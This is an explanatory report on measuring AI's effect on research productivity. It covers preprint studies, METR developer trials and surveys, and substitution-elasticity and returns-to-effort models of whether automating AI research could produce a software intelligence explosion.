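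However, the 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it is weak evidence about whether science as a whole became narrower after AI arrived. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, those papers can cover a narrow range of subjects while the rest of science covers as wide a range as before. Science as a whole would narrow only if researchers gave up other subjects to write AI papers.

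### More manuscripts, less informative prose

Language models such as ChatGPT help with a different part of the work, which is writing, in any subject. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review. They had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in wording to detect language models' help in later abstracts. They counted a scientist as an "adopter" from the first abstract that showed these signs. They then compared the change in adopters' output with the change among similar scientists whose abstracts showed no signs of this help.

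After adopting AI tools, scientists posted 36 per cent more manuscripts in an archive dominated by physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences. The gains were largest among scientists who probably found writing in English hardest. They ranged from 43 to 89 per cent for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the increase came from faster writing. Getting results into print sooner is useful, but the increase in manuscripts does not mean that scientists made discoveries 36 to 60 per cent faster.

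The method also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a scientist has to post a paper to be identified as an adopter. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of abstracts written without AI. A scientist who posts ten such papers after 2022 has a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 10 per cent for one who posts two. Among scientists with identical past records, those whose output happened to grow would be more likely to count as adopters. Kusumegi and colleagues ran many checks and still found a positive association, but they do not describe it as causal.

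To test whether writing style still indicated the quality of the research, the researchers scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, at a time when they have more manuscripts to read. The reversal does not show that the extra papers were worse on average, because it compares AI-assisted papers with one another.

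Adopters showed no sign of reading more narrowly. They cited more books, and their other references were slightly newer and no more famous than before. Hao and colleagues' result may differ because analysing data with machine learning requires a large dataset, while a language model can help someone search the literature on any subject.

In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported large gains among materials scientists who used AI. His paper still comes up in discussions of AI and science, but MIT disavowed it in May 2025, and its figures can't be relied on.

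### Randomised trials with software developers

Programmers work on many separate tasks, so an experimenter can randomly choose which ones they may do with AI. This avoids the bias that arises when programmers choose for themselves whether to use it. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers working on established projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

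Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks had taken them 19 per cent longer with AI. Both the slowdown and the early 2025 tools they used are now long out of date. The more lasting result is that the developers misjudged even the direction of the effect after months of direct experience.

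METR, where Becker and colleagues work, began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new developers (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Trial began | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

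Both of the later estimates suggest a speed-up, although neither rules out zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they held back certain tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

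A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few of the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but saves only 5 per cent on the other seven. AI saves 18.5 per cent of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 per cent.

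Task times had also become unreliable, because developers who set an AI agent to work often turned to something else while they waited and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some developers abandoned tasks that they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

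*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) roughly estimates how much the missing tasks and developers could affect the measured speed-up. METR's data show an overall speed-up of about 6 per cent. Adding assumptions about the missing data that deliberately favour AI raises this to about 20 per cent. The higher figure is a test of how much selection could change the result, not a best guess, but it is still far below what many developers report.

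### What technical workers report

With its trial in difficulty, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

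The gain in speed can differ from the gain in value because people change what they do once a tool makes some tasks faster. Suppose an analyst spends 90% of her day on analysis and 10% on charts, and AI then makes charts ten times faster. Her old day's work now takes 0.91 of a day, a speed-up of 1.1 times. If she starts spending half of each day on charts, her new day's work would have taken five and a half days without AI, so she could truthfully report a speed-up of 5.5 times. But most of the extra charts were not worth making before, so the value of her work has risen by less than 5.5 times. METR (2026) gives the general rule that the gain in value lies between the speed-up on the old mix of tasks and the speed-up on the new one.

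Even the answers about value are probably too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured effects, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

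Respondents seemed to value the tools. The median respondent would have given up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep them for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries and the answers varied enormously.

The respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, during the months when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. They could still be right, because they were different people doing different work. The first trial is the only study METR knows of that has compared people's beliefs about their gains with measurements on the same tasks. Its developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked 0.84 times as fast as without it, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overstated the value of their work to the same degree, gains of 1.4 to 2 times would shrink to between 0.9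 and 1.3 times. This correction is based on 16 developers and on tools that people no longer use, and the error may well have changed as people gained experience with AI.

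## Why can a task become ten times faster and the research only slightly faster?

Suppose a researcher spends 30 per cent of her time writing code, and a tool makes coding ten times faster. If she needs as much code as before, a project that took 100 hours now takes 73, so she works 1.37 times as fast. Even if the tool wrote the code instantly, the project would take 70 hours, and she would work 1.43 times as fast.

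Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. Each further speedup of the same part helps less. After the first tenfold speedup, coding takes up 4 per cent of the researcher's time, so a second tenfold speedup makes her only 4 per cent faster.

Amdahl's law could account for many of the small effects that economists have found. The Kinect raised specialists' output by 9 per cent, which is what they would gain from a tool that eliminated 8 per cent of their work. Faster screening of drug candidates did not shorten clinical trials.

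### Doing more of what has become cheap

The 1.37 figure is based on the researcher writing exactly as much code per project as before. In practice, people do more of a task when it becomes faster, and use it to replace some of their slower work.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily one kind of work can replace another. If one kind of work takes 1 per cent less time relative to another, a researcher who uses her time well will do about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. When coding becomes ten times faster, she writes no more code per unit of other work if σ = 0, about 3 times as much if σ = 0.5, 10 times as much if σ = 1 and 100 times as much if σ = 2.

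Economists often assume that σ is the same whatever the mix of work, which they call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If a task took up a share s of a researcher's time and becomes g times faster, the CES form gives

speed-up = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, this formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, g^s. For the researcher who spent 30 per cent of her time coding, that gives an overall speedup of 10^0.3, or about 2.

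| σ | Speed-up if coding is 10 times faster | Speed-up if coding is instant | Share of time spent coding after the tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 12% |
| 1 | 2.00 | No limit | 30% |
| 2 | 3.70 | No limit | 81% |

If σ is below 1, the work that the tool does not help with limits how much faster the research can get, but if σ is 1 or above there is no limit, because code can replace more and more of the other work. The same tool can therefore make the researcher 1.37 or 3.7 times as fast, depending on σ, and we could not tell which by timing her coding.

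### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used this model to estimate how much AI was helping researchers at Anthropic. The company had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code was worth as much as before, and that AI helped with nothing else. He also assumed that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. Under these assumptions, their uplift in the Cobb-Douglas case is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

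Other values of σ give almost the same answer, because the eightfold figure measures how much code people produced, not how fast they wrote it. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They could then have produced eight times as much only if they had become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more of their time on it, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. Kwa's equation for this is

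increase in code output = g^σ ÷ uplift^(σ−1)

and together with the CES formula it gives these results:

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold rise in code is impossible at σ = 0, where every project needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding would then let researchers finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. Kwa also finds it implausible that coding is more than 23 times faster or takes up less than 17 per cent of researchers' time, so he puts σ at 0.5 or above.

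That inference holds only if the extra code is useful. People could also write eight times as much code because it has become easy or fun, whatever the value of σ. Kwa says his colleagues at METR now generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks.

He tried several adjustments. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Correcting for a value near the middle of that range lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But if AI makes the rest of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 rises to 3.22.

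Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, but Nate Rush, also at METR, suggested that the increase in useful code might be closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. That would make the uplift only 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas version. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers now divide their time, which would help to estimate σ.

### How many of the tasks can AI do?

Kwa's calculation fixes the share of work that AI can help with at one half, and Benjamin Jones examines what happens as that share grows. In his model, the research budget is fixed, and managers shift money between people and machines as the machines improve. His main examples use σ = 0.5. The ceiling on progress is then 1/s², where s is the share of spending that goes to tasks the improved machines cannot do.

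About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to labour. If every machine that researchers already use became infinitely productive and people kept all their present tasks, research would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of the other third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as particle accelerators. If AI could do only half of what that money pays for, infinite intelligence would make research only 1.44 times as fast.

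The maximum possible speed-up rises steeply when AI also takes over tasks now done by people. If all the machines were infinitely productive, automating a quarter of human tasks would allow a fourfold speed-up, and automating 90 per cent would allow a 225-fold one. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over at least about half of what human researchers do. If it takes over 60 per cent, reaching tenfold also requires machines to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80 per cent they need to become only 10 times as productive. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

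Jones takes his value of σ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. But they compared teams of different people, and people may not combine with machines the way they combine with each other. Jones also points out that his computer runs in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. That fits a low σ, but also a higher σ if regressions were only a small part of the work.

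The limit on how much research can speed up also rises as AI improves. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets AI do more research with the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an acceleration if automation spreads quickly enough.

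According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026. This does not mean that AI does 90 per cent of the research. People still do much of the work of choosing problems and judging results, and those tasks would limit how much faster the research as a whole could become.

### Adding researchers without adding chips

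AI research also needs experiment compute. To estimate how much faster research as a whole would go, Kwa borrows a Cobb-Douglas formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which researchers' labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has 0.45. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast.

If labour and compute substitute for each other less easily than this, compute sets a ceiling. The ceiling is also lower than the one for tasks at the same σ. A researcher who saves time on coding can spend it on something else, but a company with a surplus of AI researchers cannot turn them into chips. The CES form for fixed amounts of the two inputs is

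research effort = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where a is the weight on labour. With equal weights and constant compute, it gives these speed-ups:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

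The value of σ changes the result by less than a factor of two when labour increases tenfold, but by a factor of 16 when it increases a thousandfold. The dispute over compute therefore matters most if AI labour becomes far more abundant than human labour has ever been.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI companies. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the cost of renting chips. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

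One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58. At that value, labour could substitute for compute so well that a shortage of chips would not put an upper limit on research output. But the estimate assumes that a unit of compute is equally useful however large the models have become. Testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment, so cheaper chips do not always make tests cheaper.

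Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with the number of "near-frontier experiments" a company could run as the input, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. This time σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two results conflict because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

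Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the estimate of −0.10 depends on how headcount moved with prices and model size. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate by Josh You, in which experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10 per cent. If the true ratio stayed constant, an error in its size would not affect the estimates, but if it changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

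The estimate of 2.58 for σ also depends on the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, a value at which compute sets a ceiling. Companies may also have bought more chips because they had learned that larger models work better, not because chips had become cheaper, which would make the estimate too high. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

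### Will compute hold AI research back?

Those who expect a bottleneck argue that researchers cannot tell whether an idea works until they try it. Better researchers can choose better experiments, but eventually progress depends on how many experiments they can run. Each discovery may take more experiments as the easy ones run out. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, even unlimited labour would make AI software improve only about six times as fast.

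Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by perhaps a factor of two, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. Their data also show what happens when a factory gets more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. And σ tends to be higher over long periods, because companies reorganise to use whatever they have most of, which AI researchers might do in days. Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1 for AI research, based on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers, not on measurements.

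Much of Davidson's case rests on small experiments. If researchers can predict from a small model how an idea will work in a large one, they can test many more ideas on the same chips. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments at any given level of capability. Davidson adds that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. However, the number of AI researchers rose over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of fewer large experiments.

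Small experiments help little if the most valuable improvements work only at large scale. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a central point of disagreement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a handful of innovations that help more as training compute grows. If so, a company might need large experiments to find the next such innovation, however many AI researchers it had.

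Researchers can also get more from each experiment by designing it better or stopping it early when it is clearly failing. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. If they are right, better thinking could speed up progress a lot without more compute, but the sample is small and none of them has seen such a situation.

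Companies' spending seems at first to count against strong complementarity. If σ were well below 1, companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, but they have kept buying more. One reader of Davidson's article estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers had grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, the shortage of researchers should by now have made extra chips nearly worthless.

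But the strength of this objection, like Whitfill and Wu's estimates, depends on whether researchers need chips or large experiments. If progress requires near-frontier experiments, which keep getting more expensive, companies have to spend more on chips just to run the same number. Strong complementarity would then produce rising spending. The spending record is therefore good evidence against a low σ for raw compute, but weak evidence about σ for large experiments.

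Limited compute can slow research even if it sets no upper limit on research speed. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has an exponent of about two-thirds. With compute held fixed, ten times as much labour makes research only 2.2 times as fast. They propose giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much compute matters.

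Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying researchers' labour at random, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. But few managers could judge the effect of doubling precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would speed up progress 1.33 times at σ = 0.5 and 1.47 times at σ = 2.58. With ten times the researchers, the speed-ups would be 1.8 and 4.6 times.

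## What returns to effort do software and AI research show?

Even if compute does not limit AI research, progress could still slow down because improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The parameter r measures this effect as the number of times a field's output doubles when its cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy. While people do the research, r = 1 is not a threshold. But if AI systems did all of it, better software would also provide more researchers. Without other bottlenecks, progress would then accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if r were below 1.

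### The threshold at r = 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Whether the next doubling takes more or less time depends on how many papers it needs.

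| Papers needed for each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as for the last | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 0.63 |
| 2 times as many | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 |

In the last row, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible. The value of r has to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a chip can do, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

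The same threshold follows from the idea production function. With a fixed number of chips, AI research effort S grows in proportion to software efficiency A, so the function becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. The gap between λ and β determines how fast it speeds up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. It starts from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

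However, a λ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Evidence from sudden changes in research effort supports a λ of only 0.2 to 0.8. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, each doubling would take 91 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about three and a half years.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

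### Dividing one growth rate by another

Economists can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. On a steady path, where both growth rates are constant, the condition that S^λ and A^β rise equally fast gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S

Both growth rates have to be logarithmic, which means counting doublings. If efficiency triples every year (1.58 doublings) while research effort doubles (one doubling), r is 1.58.

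The ratio is wrong if the field's growth rate is itself changing. As Cunningham and colleagues show, the idea production function implies that

percentage change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S − β × growth rate of A

On a steady path, the two terms on the right cancel. If progress is speeding up, the first term is larger and dividing the growth rates underestimates r, while if progress is slowing down, it overestimates r.

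For example, in a field with λ = β = 0.5, r is 1. Suppose effort and output have both grown by 20 per cent a year for a long time, and then growth in effort drops to 5 per cent. Output is still growing at 20 per cent at that moment, so the ratio of output growth to effort growth jumps to 4. Ten years later, output is growing at 12 per cent and the ratio is 2.4.

A field returns to a steady path faster when its research effort is growing quickly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that half the gap to that path closes within months in AI, because companies are adding compute quickly. With λ = 0.5 and research effort that triples every year, closing half the gap takes about 15 months. The ratio should therefore be more reliable for AI companies than for slow-growing fields, as long as the companies' inputs have been growing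 steadily.

### Stockfish

The best data on software research come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that programmers have improved in hundreds of small steps. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted each gain in Elo rating into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect, at about 99 points per doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests run per day on Fishtest, the project's platform for testing proposed changes.

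Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the idea production function with random variation added, using maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. They allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish had improved abruptly in 2020 when programmers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

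This method gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. The standard error for r was 0.15, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1. The value of λ is close to the 0.4 or 0.5 that other evidence suggests.

The simple ratio is almost three times too high because Stockfish's efficiency was growing much faster than the growth in testing could sustain. At the fitted values, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19 per cent a year. Efficiency growth that started at 55 per cent a year would fall halfway to 19 per cent in about three years.

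Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately for Stockfish because testing and efficiency did not rise in step. In the US economy, research effort and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

The Stockfish estimate has weaknesses too. There is good evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), but when Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than a model that ignored testing. They also could not correct for the possibility that programmers run more tests when they have promising ideas. Fishtest's tests are games that computers play, so the input is closer to experiment compute than to labour, and we cannot infer from the r of 0.83 for tests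 what would happen if the number of programmers grew and the computers stayed the same.

### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues studied four more fields. Two are the AI fields of computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error). The others are SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits.

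Each field had only one average rate of improvement, which is too little data for maximum likelihood. The estimates therefore come from Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and narrows it to fit the data.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
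| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The medians are all above 1, but they depend on the simple ratio more than they appear to, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that made steady exponential growth the typical outcome. The assumption of steady exponential growth failed for Stockfish, and a single average growth rate is not enough to tell whether it also failed here.

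The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, is based on some of the weakest data. Another paper had found that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance to get a doubling time for the software. SAT solvers improved much faster than that rate on some problems and much more slowly on others.

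Research effort in all four fields means the number of people who published papers on the subject. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only people whose papers also involved deep learning, which few researchers used in 2012. The simple ratio of 1.45 implies that this group grew by about 90 per cent a year. The total number of computer vision researchers probably grew more slowly, and counting all of them would have given a higher r.

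Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same approach to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, while the intervals for the other two fields include 1.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

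Forethought starts from Erdil and colleagues' estimates and gives most weight to the 1.4 for computer vision, because computer vision is closer to the most advanced AI than the other areas are. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) relies heavily on earlier estimates that Forethought also uses, so agreement between these works is not independent confirmation.

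As a rough check, Eth and Davidson looked at algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. But most programmers do not do research on algorithms, and nearly half of the families hardly improved, which would make their r close to zero.

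Eth and Davidson then adjust for gains that these figures leave out. Companies also improve models after the main training run, for example with further training on specific tasks, better prompts or software that lets a model use tools, and other methods make models run faster. These gains multiply those from more efficient training, so they could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities could plausibly double r again. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total intellectual output as running twice as many copies would.

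Eth and Davidson's best guess after these adjustments is an r of about 1 to 4. This is a judgement, since applying both adjustments in full to 1.4 would give 5.6. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and AI researchers on a fixed set of chips would not. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if companies can gain a lot from improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts. The range is proportionally centred on 1. They think self-accelerating progress is reasonably likely but that nobody can be confident either way.

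### Newer figures for language models

Current estimates of how fast AI software improves range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10 per year. The lowest estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 per year from the performance of two families of models. Chan and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a factor of 6.3 per year. The highest estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Epoch AI's 2026 article on software progress, covers every stage of making a model.

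Cunningham and colleagues also report that the total staff of leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. Dividing the growth rates gives these values of r:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | If staff doubles each year | If staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 6.3 times | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

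Every value is at least 1, but the threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, mostly before the period the staff figures cover. The staff figures also include people who do no research. If companies hired these people faster than researchers, research effort grew more slowly than the table assumes and r is higher. The figures also leave out outside researchers, whose ideas companies use. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r too.

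AI's own contribution, however, will make a ratio based on staff increasingly overstate r, because research effort is now growing faster than the number of employees. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Compute grew alongside staff

Between 2022 and 2025, AI companies added chips faster than they hired people, so some of the progress that the table attributes to staff came from the additional experiments those chips allowed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year and its spending on compute by about 3.7, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year.

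Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill also count compute, with a weight of two-thirds because they estimate that it takes up about that share of research spending. This lowers r to just under 1, which is the return when companies add researchers and chips together. If companies add only researchers, r is multiplied by labour's one-third weight and falls to about 0.3, close to the value for the US economy. The same correction would lower Ho and Whitfill's estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

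The correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists have not managed to measure. Whitfill and colleagues consider an extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input that matters, so adding researchers achieves nothing, however fast efficiency has been growing. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, but it is consistent with the steady growth in both compute and AI performance since 2019. We therefore cannot tell from the historical record whether r for labour alone is above 1 or close to zero.

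### Some improvements work only at large scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress depends on the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If research staff doubled every year, the simple ratio would be 1.3 for the largest models and 0.6 for small ones. One reason for the difference is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues note that it saves far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones.

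Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show why this matters when the number of chips is fixed. Let A be the quality of a company's algorithms and T its training compute, and suppose a model's capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

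Past estimates of r include the benefit of moving to larger scales, so they are too high for a company that can't expand. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale.

Data on image recognition give an idea of how large the error could be. OpenAI tracked the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance from 2012 to 2019. This measure leaves out improvements that help only more capable systems. It shows efficiency doubling every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in the data that Erdil and colleagues used. Using the slower rate reduces the simple ratio for computer vision from 1.45 to about 0.8. Part of the difference may be because the two measures cover different years.

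### Training a model and running it

The number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. Estimates of r for AI research instead use the efficiency of training, as Chan and colleagues point out. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, but it does not directly let the company run more copies of that model.

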